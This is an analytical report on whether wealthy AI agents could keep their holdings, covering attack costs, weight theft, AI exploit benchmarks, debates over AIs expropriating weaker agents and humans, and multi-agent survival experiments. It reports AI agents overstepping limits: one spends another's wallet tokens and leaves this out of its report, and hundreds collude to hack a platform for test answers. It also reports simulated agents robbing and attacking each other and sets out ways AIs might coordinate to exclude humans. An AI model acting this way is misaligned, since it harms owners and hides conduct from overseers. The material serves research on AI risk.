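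AI companies reinvest on a large scale, though they are principals and can also spend investors' money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates lasted five years, Anthropic's spending would grow about 4.2 times as much as OpenAI's. But Anthropic would then be spending about $41 trillion a year, more than the US economy now produces, so its growth will have to slow long before then.

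## Is it cheaper to take digital holdings or to defend them?

The more an agent reinvests, the more a rival could take from it. Stealing holdings worth $V$ is profitable on average if

$$p\,s\,V > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds, $s$ is the share of the value that reaches the attacker, and $C$ is everything the attacker expects to spend, including any punishment. Suppose a leader keeps 1,000 units in one account, an attack has a 10% chance of success, and the attacker would keep 90% of what it took. The attack is worth up to 90 units to the attacker. Preventing it is worth up to 100 units to the leader, which would lose all 1,000 if the attack succeeded. A holder can therefore afford to outspend any one attacker, and the margin widens as the share that reaches the attacker falls.

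### How much reaches the taker

| Holdings | The attacker mainly spends on | The defender mainly spends on | Value that reaches the taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank money | Fraud and hiding the trail | Identity checks and payment delays | Whatever leaves the banks' reach in time |
| Cryptocurrency | Searching for a flaw or a key | Checking code before launch and guarding keys | Nearly all, if the tokens are easy to sell |
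| Computing power | Getting into an account or machine | Watching for unusual use | The hours until someone evicts the taker |
| Model weights | Getting in and moving a very large file out | Limiting access and outgoing data | The whole file, but only part of the income |
| Data centres | Force, then skilled staff | Guards, walls and spare power | Little, unless the site survives intact |

A thief who copies model weights leaves the owner's copy intact but ends the owner's exclusive use of the model. Suppose a leader earns 10 units a year from a model that no rival can match. A rival steals a copy, the two compete for customers, and prices fall until each earns 2 units. The leader loses 8 units a year, of which the thief gains 2 and customers gain 6 through lower prices. Stealing weights to sell access to them is therefore a better way to end a competitor's lead than to make money. The leader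 can't undo the theft by recovering the file, because nobody can prove that the thief kept no other copy.

A large model is easier to defend because it takes longer to copy. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. If the owner limits the data leaving the servers that hold it to one megabyte a second, a full copy takes 23 days. But the limit has to leave room for the answers customers pay for, so a busy service can't set it very low.

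An attacker that takes over a data centre's software can use the chips at once, but the owner's staff can still cut the power. To keep the chips, the attacker would have to capture the building. A common rule of thumb in ground warfare is that attackers need three times the defender's strength at the point where they break through (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*). Even a successful assault may wreck the equipment.

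### Programs that prey on programs

Criminals' programs have competed for control of other people's computers for years. Mirai, which hijacked hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and routers in 2016, shut down competing malware on the devices it entered and blocked common ways in. Restarting a device removed Mirai and left the device open to whichever program reached it first. Mirai's operators didn't own the devices, so they couldn't turn to a court or provider for help keeping control. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents with conflicting goals also used malware against one another.

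Trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain have lost much larger sums. Some of these bots profit by trading just before and after someone else does. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno lured such bots into a trap and made about $25 million in 12 seconds. They ran a validator, a computer that checks transactions before they enter the blockchain, and exploited a flaw in software that most validators use. Prosecutors said the brothers had prepared for months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

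Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and other crimes in May 2024. A three-week trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). A year later, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them because the government had not shown that they made any material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, *Code is Law*, 2026). She did not rule on whether the scheme was moral or broke other laws.

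The bots ended up with trades they had not chosen, so this was expropriation in the sense used here, even though the judge found no fraud. The ruling lowers the punishment that someone who does something similar should expect, though two and a half years of prosecution may still deter some people.

A particularly active Ethereum bot, JaredFromSubway.eth, lost about $7.5 million in June 2026. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* describes a trap built from fake tokens and small wins. The attacker prepared it over several weeks and emptied the bot's account in a single transaction, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*. About two-thirds of the stolen funds were in dollar-linked tokens, which their issuers can freeze before the attacker exchanges them.

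Both traps worked because the bots took any trade that looked profitable, which was also how they made money. These are the clearest cases so far of successful automated traders losing their wealth to attackers. But people planned at least the first attack, and the victims were narrow trading programs, not general-purpose agents. Bots that keep their money also get little news coverage, so the two cases don't show how often rich bots lose theirs.

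### The incidents of 2026

Some of the AI agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 were not trying to accumulate wealth. On June 26, an internal OpenAI research model was trying to get a trading app to run on a test version of Ethereum. It needed tokens to pay the fees, but OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend tokens. The model found and used someone else's wallet, whose recovery phrase was public. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model considered whether it had permission and decided that spending the tokens was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value.

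The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only three months later, in an audit of earlier runs. The loss was trivial, but the delay matters for the argument that fear of retaliation protects property, because other agents can't punish a theft that even the developer has missed.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, while Anderson says they wanted the answers.

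Some agents used weaknesses that others had shared, and might have failed without them. They also cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. However, Anderson points to Anthropic results in which cooperating agents found about as many flaws as separate ones for the same amount of computing. The main benefit of attacking together may therefore be speed, which gives defenders less time to respond. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with fewer restrictions on hacking, so the break-in is weak evidence of how agents behave under normal supervision.

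The two incidents show that agents may take resources as a step towards an ordinary task, as Omohundro predicted, and that hundreds of agents can join an attack without any human organising them. Neither incident was a theft between rich rival agents. The wallet's tokens were nearly worthless, and Hugging Face, a company, was not competing with the agents for anything.

### What an attack costs

In an Anthropic project, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 attack simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched smart contracts with no known flaws in October 2025. The models found two new flaws, together worth $3,694 to a thief. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476 in computing, so the thief would have made $218.

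One attempt on one contract cost $1.22 on average, but nearly all attempts found nothing, so each success cost $1,738. An owner has only its own contract to check and could have run the same model on it before launch for about $1.22, which is a large advantage for any defender that does so.

Defenders who find a flaw may still be unable to get it fixed. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from one contract's developers and could not contact the other's. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk in the first contract. Four days after the AI found the flaw in the second, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Attacks on bigger targets also succeed. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from users of Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting the way it rounded numbers.

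Attacking is also getting cheaper. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of the 2,849 attempts fell by the same proportion, the thief's profit would rise from $218 to about $2,700, as long as nobody else found the flaws first.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit all 12 contracts in a newer test, taking $35 million in simulation. Real attackers had already exploited these contracts, so the test measures how well the model can use an existing flaw, not how many contracts holding large sums have one.

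Company networks protect much more than cryptocurrency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many security best practices and has no way in built on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

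Suppose breaking into a real network took 1,000 times as much computing, only one attempt in ten succeeded, and the thief kept 90% of the value. Leaving punishment aside, an attack would still make money on average if the network protected more than about $1.9 million, so computing bills alone would not deter attacks on very rich agents.

However, the test probably makes attacking look easier than it is. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran without the safeguards they have in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges but none in the top "Elite" category.

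Poorer agents can also afford to attack. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months in an older AISI network test. The same amount of processing cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though these prices don't show how far each model got.

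### When the defender has AI too

AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks lack active defenders, which can greatly reduce what attackers capture. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared AI attackers' results on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attackers captured every target without a defender and none against the best defensive set-up. On a military-style network, the number of machines they controlled fell from all 16 to none. On a business network, a defender cut the number of captured machines by only 45%, but also slowed the attack to a third of its speed.

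In one set-up, a single defending agent started with administrator access to every machine, which any owner can grant but an attacker has to work to gain. Partly for this reason, a defender may not need to be as capable as the attacker. A small model that was nearly useless for attacking protected the simpler networks as well as a leading model did. On the business network, the small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model, but then failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

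Defenders also have to keep their systems running. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in a series of contests. Defenders repaired flaws in 54% of cases, while attackers gained access in only 28%. But defenders succeeded in just 24% of cases if their service also had to stay available, and in 15% if they had to prevent every intrusion. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' success rate. A rich agent that trades around the clock has to stay available, since shutting down for repairs would stop its income.

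### Why growing investment can help attackers first

These results come from particular models and networks, and both sides will soon have better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when both invest more. Suppose a defender's software has $N$ flaws, and that the attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and repairs $D$. If the two search independently, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows is on average

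$$S = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

as long as neither $A$ nor $D$ exceeds $N$. The table uses 100 flaws. Its last column shows how much effort an attacker needs, as a share of the defender's, to expect to find one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Effort needed for one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11% |
| 50 | 25 | 4% |
| 90 | 9 | 11% |
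| 99 | 1 | 101% |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, the defender's repairs remove the attacker's opportunities faster than the attacker finds new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border that the attacker can exploit by concentrating its forces, while a large enough army covers the whole border.

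The last column shows that even after a leader has repaired 90% of its flaws, a rival can expect to find another with only a ninth of the leader's effort. The leader becomes much safer only when it has found nearly all of its flaws.

AI could get defenders there by making searches cheap enough for them to find nearly all flaws. Defenders would also benefit if attackers used the same AI models and so tended to find the same flaws. But the model assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas a growing agent keeps adding software. It also assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. If a defender finds all 100 flaws but repairs only 80 in time, an attacker that also finds all 100 can exploit any of the other 20, and more searching won't help the defender.

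### Can the richest agent buy safety?

Wealth makes an agent a better target. Xiao and colleagues found that the loot from a contract depended mainly on how much it held, and that the complexity of its code had no reliable effect. But wealth also makes security easier to afford, because checking a program takes about the same work however much the program protects. If thorough protection costs 50 units, an agent with 100 units would spend half its holdings on it, while an agent with 10,000 would spend only 0.5%.

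However, a leader has to keep out every rival. Suppose its systems have 1,000 flaws and it repairs 990 of them. Each of 20 rivals has about a fiftieth of the leader's resources and finds 20 flaws. On average, a single rival finds only 0.2 flaws that the leader missed, but the 20 rivals together find about three, even if they don't form a coalition. If one break-in can empty the leader's main account, the contest is highly decisive even though a poor agent started it.

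The leader can respond by adding layers of defence. If a thief has to get through three independent layers, with a 20% chance at each, its chance of success is 0.8%. The chance that at least one of 20 such thieves succeeds is about 15%. That may still be too high for an agent with all its wealth in one place.

Dividing the holdings among vaults helps only if a thief can't open them all in the same way. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting a flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also attacked other pools of money with the same flaw. An agent that uses one design for all its vaults, which is the easiest way to build them, may therefore gain little protection from dividing its holdings.

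A leader with a human or corporate principal has better options. It can keep its money in banks that can stop suspicious payments, and its computing in data centres whose staff can physically shut out an intruder. It can also test its own systems with the best available models before weaker rivals get access to equally good ones. These precautions should protect a large leader from most poorer agents, though not from a rival with similar models and plenty of computing. An agent that has no principal and relies mainly on cryptocurrency would find it much harder to stay safe.

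Even successful defence can be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires many weapons and any war is large. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. Where attackers have a moderate advantage, AI agents could spend heavily on security and still lose a great deal when it failed.

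## Would stronger agents respect what weaker ones own?

A rich agent can become weaker than its rivals. If it made its money with the best model of its time, newer models may let its rivals break its defences easily. Its holdings are then safe only if those rivals choose to leave them alone.

### The case for exclusion

Property can be secure within a group whose members take whatever they like from everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think powerful AIs could form such a group. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Two AIs could similarly respect each other's property while taking what humans own, and neither would conclude that the other was dishonest. Both would get more this way than if they also protected owners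 who couldn't resist much.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. They can't predict when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would eventually hold nearly all the real power.

They are writing about humans, but a rich agent that is several model generations out of date could be in a similar position to the mice. If it can't threaten the newer agents and does nothing they need, it depends on a rule they can change.

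Newer agents could exclude an older one even if they were rivals. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an earlier form of Yudkowsky's worry, in which AIs keep one another in check but still act as an unchecked government towards humans. European states did something similar at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. Though rivals and often enemies, they agreed on rules for claiming African land, and no African ruler took part.

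### The fear of falling behind

Guive Assadi replies that agents that are strong today will later be weak. In the AXRP interview of February 2026, he imagined a world with humans and three kinds of AI, labelled A to C from least to most capable. If the stronger AIs robbed the humans, the A AIs would realise that they could be next. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the A AIs would still do useful work while the humans did none, so the stronger AIs could choose to rob only the useless. Assadi answered that the A AIs would one day be useless too and would have savings to lose, which gives them a reason to oppose robbing the useless.

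How much restraint this produces depends on how likely an agent is to fall behind. Suppose an agent has holdings worth $H$ and could get loot worth $L$ by joining a raid on outdated owners. If it joins, the raid establishes a rule that outdated agents lose everything, so the agent will lose its own holdings when newer agents overtake it. Let $q$ be the chance of this in any year, and let $d$ again be the weight the agent gives to next year compared with this one. The agent does at least as well by staying out if

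$$L \le \frac{d\,q\,H}{1-d(1-q)}$$

If an agent holds 100 units and $d$ is 0.9, the limit is 64 units if the agent has a 20% chance of falling behind each year, 15 units if the chance is 2%, and zero if it can never fall behind. Rich agents that expect to be overtaken soon therefore have the strongest reason to protect older owners, and fast progress strengthens that reason.

However, the formula assumes that one agent's decision settles whether the rule takes hold. If joining the raid makes the rule only 10 percentage points more likely, the limit falls from 64 units to 6.4. Filan raised a real case of this problem, the argument that humans should stop eating animals to set a good example for future AIs. His impression was that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi said he might reconsider his own diet. One person's diet has almost no effect on how AIs will treat people,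 and one agent's restraint among thousands may have just as little effect on whether the rule takes hold.

Upgrades weaken the fear further. An agent whose principal keeps moving it to newer models doesn't become obsolete, so its $q$ may be close to zero, and it has little reason to protect competing agents that can't upgrade. Assadi replied in the interview that if AIs can keep upgrading, perhaps humans can too. Filan thought this would be harder for humans, because developers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain that way.

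The fear also disappears for the most capable AIs if progress ever stops. They would have no successors to worry about, and the AIs just below them would expect to be robbed whatever they did. Assadi thinks the economy would keep changing even if science were finished, much as children's fads do, so the best AI for one period might not be the best for the next. He admits this is speculative.

Filan's other argument is that the strongest AIs might fear something like a general strike. He imagined top AIs that do 60% of all work and will never be obsolete, with weaker AIs doing the other 40%. If the weaker AIs saw the top AIs rob humans, they might demand higher wages to make up for the risk. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 units a year and ask for 5% more, or 2 extra units a year. If the top AIs have a $d$ of 0.9, paying this forever is equivalent to losing 18 units today, so they would still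 rob humans of property worth 50 units. With a $d$ of 0.98, the loss is equivalent to 98 units, and they would not.

Filan pointed out that the top AIs could also take the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, whereas an army that conquers Alaska can't use the land to copy itself. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs, unlike Alaskans with their land, could easily destroy their computers first. He added that small models may always be the cheapest choice for simple, repetitive work, in which case the attackers would have to rebuild those models. Filan expected owners of very valuable computers to protect them better, and the two left the question open.

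### Where the line would fall

Exclusion is easier if the strong agents agree on whom to exclude. Otherwise, each time they rob the weakest agents, the next weakest have to wonder whether they will be robbed next. Assadi expects many kinds of AI with different levels of skill at coordination, and so no obvious gap that separates the strong from the weak. Agents may struggle even to agree on a single ranking, because skills don't go together in AIs as they do in people. A model can beat most professional programmers at competition problems and still struggle with work that a junior developer finds easy.

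Assadi's example of peaceful inequality is Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. But police and courts protect him, and Amazon can't overrule them. The example therefore shows that a huge gap in sophistication need not end in robbery when both sides are subject to the same state, but not what Amazon would do if it were stronger than the state.

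A sudden jump in ability might draw a clear line between stronger and weaker agents, which a gradual difference does not. Humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) argues that this is because we can't communicate with them, not because they are weak or useless. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day if we could make them an offer. New AIs won't face that barrier because they will be able to talk to humans and older AIs. Grace concedes, though, that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us.

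Filan thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already found every major way to coordinate. His best example of a new one is simulating another mind well enough to predict what it will do. Assadi agrees that this would be useful, for instance to check whether a possible business partner commits fraud in any of 1,000 simulated situations. But he argues that if several such advances in coordination lie ahead, the AIs that make one will worry about missing the next. If only one is left, the AIs that make it won't have that worry, and Assadi has to rely on the threat of a strike.

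### Inspection, joint successors and mergers

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have ways of trusting each other that humans lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonest plans, or redesign themselves so that others could read them. These abilities could divide agents into clear groups even if skill varies smoothly, because an agent either can verify another's promise or can't. Newer agents that could verify one another would have a reason to deal on easy terms among themselves, while an older agent that nobody could read would be excluded, however rich it was.

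AIs might even merge rather than remain separate parties. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai compares them to two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each may hide information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers acting in the owners' interests. Dai suggests that AIs may find merging much more attractive than corporations do.

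A merged AI could pursue a weighted mix of the original goals. Suppose agents A and B each have a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score according to how much the agent wants it. In the simplest version, the merged AI maximises

$$U = w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the two scores and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The agents bargain over $w$, and a stronger A can insist on a higher one. Each should agree only if it expects to do at least as well as it would alone.

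Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* to argue against Hanson's hope that robots will treat people according to the law they use among themselves. If AIs can merge, they don't need law to keep the peace with one another, so they would have no shared law to extend to anyone else.

But today's AIs may not have explicit utility functions to merge, as *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* points out. It compares AIs reading each other's code to two people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Developers can average the weights of two similar models, but the result won't necessarily pursue a fair mix of both parties' goals.

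Two AIs could instead build a new AI to represent them both. They could agree on a design, build it where both can watch, and transfer their holdings in instalments so that neither risks everything at once. Either of the two might still hide a flaw in the new AI, as with the treaty bots that Assadi doubts.

Assadi adds that a less sophisticated party may lack the skill to design or inspect a treaty bot. He means this as a limit on AI coordination, but it also supports the argument that stronger agents would exclude weaker ones, since two leading agents might both be able to check a design that an older agent can't. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about humans, who probably couldn't tell a fair proposal from a swindle.

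Better verification could therefore hurt weak owners at first and help them later. When no agent can verify another's intentions, they all have to judge by past behaviour, so robbing anyone may damage the robber's reputation. Weak owners are in most danger when strong agents can trust one another but weak agents cannot yet verify a treaty, because the strong then have less need to care about their reputation with everyone else. Once weak agents can verify a treaty too, they can at least join one.

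### Conquest and slavery

In several historical cases, people protected property among themselves and took it from others. Assadi thinks Tasmania is the most plausible example of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the takers. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. In the early 19th century, British settlers killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in scattered fighting. The colonial government moved most of the survivors to another island, where many died, though their people have descendants today. Assadi emphasises that the gap in technology was enormous, that the Tasmanians had no government to negotiate with, and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

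But Britain took the land of mainland Australia too, where the gap was smaller. It treated the whole continent as if nobody owned it, and this remained the law until 1992. The Crown signed seventy historic treaties with native peoples in Canada and one in New Zealand, but none in Australia, according to Quillette's *Stealing Australia and Buying New Zealand* (2025).

James Cook's 1770 voyage explains much of the difference. Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks reported that Aboriginal Australians were few, did not farm, had no interest in British goods and were unlikely to resist. But in North America, Indigenous nations could make conquest very expensive. Henry Knox, the first US secretary of war, advised Congress that a small payment for land might save a great deal of blood and money.

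This favours Yudkowsky and Soares. The British were more willing to recognise owners who could fight or trade, and in Australia they acted on reports that were partly wrong. They also kept their own property secure while excluding Aboriginal owners for two centuries, so the exclusion doesn't seem to have made settlers afraid that they would be excluded next.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi because they had moved much closer to a shared system. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged this, expecting farmers to need perhaps a tenth as much land as hunters and to give up the rest in a partly forced sale. White settlers invaded Cherokee land anyway. President Andrew Jackson then abandoned the treaties, and in 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee west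 to what is now Oklahoma.

Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other Indigenous nations stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive. The timing partly supports this argument. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* summarises research by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found many treaties and few battles until about 1830 and mostly warfare later. Congress passed the law behind the removals in 1830.

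The change could also have happened because force became easier for settlers to use. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which draws on the same research, dates the reversal to after 1840 and connects it with the standing army that the United States formed during its war with Mexico. Before then, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had more reason to look for a peaceful solution.

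The damage to trust also did little to protect the weaker side. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) shows that settlers' property rights grew stronger as Indigenous ones eroded, and that treaty terms worsened for Indigenous nations as the United States became better able to threaten force. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) similarly concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indigenous land. A rich agent whose rivals are becoming more powerful could lose its holdings the same way, through a series of deals signed under growing pressure.

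The Cherokee case also shows how a few members of a strong group can end a peace that benefits the rest. In the interview, Filan suggested each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting an expropriation, after which the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts is 39%. Assadi agreed this was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. The United States failed to police its own settlers.

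British India supports Assadi's argument better. The British left many Indian princes with their lands and titles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs until 1948, after British rule had ended. Assadi also mentions the Aztec royal family, whose members became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. In another of Assadi's examples, an adviser to the Mongols persuaded them to tax China's farmers instead of killing them and turning the country into pasture. These owners and workers survived at least partly because they were useful to their conquerors. An outdated agent might be safe for the same reason if, for example, customers still trusted its name, but an agent with nothing to offer except its wealth could not count on this.

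In the United States before the Civil War, the law protected citizens' property while treating enslaved people as property. Abraham Lincoln saw that the usual justifications for slavery could also be used to justify enslaving the slaveholders. In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, probably from 1854, he wrote that if lighter skin or superior intellect gave a man the right to enslave others, then by the same rule he should become the slave of the first person he met who had fairer skin or was more intelligent than he was.

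This is a good argument logically, but few slaveholders seem to have feared for their own freedom, and it took a war to end slavery. The law drew a racial line rather than ranking everyone by shade or intelligence, so white citizens knew they would always be on the free side.

Competing agents would find it harder to draw such a permanent line among themselves. If they ranked one another by intelligence, every new model would change the order, and Lincoln's warning would apply. The boundary between AIs and humans is much closer to the racial line, because an AI that excludes humans will never become one. AIs might therefore protect outdated AIs while still taking from people. Assadi doubts that they would divide this way and expects alliances that mix humans and AIs. As long as agents have human principals, such alliances already exist in a sense, because what an agent controls belongs to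 its principal.

### Observations that would favour each side

| What to observe | Weak owners are safer if | Weak owners are in more danger if |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in capability | Many agents advance in small steps | One agent or a small group suddenly gets far ahead |
| Commitments | Agents rely on each other's past behaviour, or even weak agents can verify a promise | Only the strongest agents can verify one another |
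| Upgrades | Most rich agents expect to fall behind | Rich agents can always move to the newest model |
| Work by weaker agents | Stronger agents still depend on it | Stronger agents can replace it with their own copies |
| Reactions to a robbery | Agents that were not robbed also avoid the thief | They keep dealing with it as before |

The two sides disagree more about gradual change than about sudden change. Even if AIs had property rights, Assadi put the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10%. Much of that risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, rapidly surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is plausible but say the question is hard to judge. Unlike Assadi, they expect weak owners to lose out even if there are many AIs of similar ability.

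If AI progress is gradual, new ways of making deals could provide early evidence. Two agents that don't trust each other might leave payment with a third party until both have delivered. If agents on the newest models could inspect one another well enough to skip this step, but still required it from agents on older models, they would have started to make the distinction that Assadi thinks is missing.

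## Do AI agents rob and disable each other in experiments?

The market experiments described earlier gave agents no way to steal. Other researchers have let AI agents rob, attack or lock out one another, usually in small simulated worlds. One population went 15 days without a theft, while agents in another were fighting within hours.

### Robbery in survival games

An early example is *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each started with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and ate 1 unit a day. Each day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, or try to rob another agent of food or land. The victim could fight back or submit. An agent that submitted became the robber's permanent subordinate, along with any subordinates of its own.

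In all four baseline runs, the agents all eventually submitted to one ruler. This took 21 days in the run the paper describes in detail. Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39% of actions before the agents had all submitted and 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average, perhaps because they kept forgetting how often they had lost. Dai and colleagues compare the outcome to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

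Much of this followed from the instructions, which told agents that they were self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained them, and that they should rob if they had less than 1 unit of food. But 10 units of land produced 5 units of food a day on average, so an agent that farmed rarely needed to rob to survive. The rules also stopped subordinates from acting against their ruler, which prevented some robberies. A rich subordinate gained protection from everyone except its ruler, which could still take as much as it liked.

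In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. The agents moved around a grid, used up energy and died when they ran out. They could collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side on a grid without food. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared, and how often they attacked when the instructions also described them as players in a simulation game.

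| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these rates are multiples of one-sixth, so each model probably had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

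Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's drop suggests that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct rather than a strategy for winning a game. The drop could also mean that GPT-4o's behaviour depends heavily on wording. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Those runs can't show whether having more energy attracts attacks, because agents could see their neighbours' positions but not their energy levels.

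### Fifteen days without punishment

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more time and freedom. They ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Each town had ten agents that could talk, vote, publish and make laws. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. Each agent started with 3 credits, which it needed to recharge its energy, and could earn more if other agents voted to reward its work.

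An agent could also steal all of a nearby agent's credits, up to 10. The victim and any witnesses would know who did it. Agents were told that theft was illegal and risky, but nobody enforced the law.

| Agents' model | Alive after 15 days | Violent acts, thefts and arson | Gini coefficient of survivors' credits | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 0.48 | 18 |
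| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Many, throughout the run | 0.51 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many, until all agents died within four days | No survivors | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No survivors | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 0.59 | 7 |

Robbers probably did not destroy the Grok town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) concluded from the published logs that agents there appeared to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. Some still had credits they could have used to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, although there was little crime among them, while all the Gemini agents survived despite a great deal of crime.

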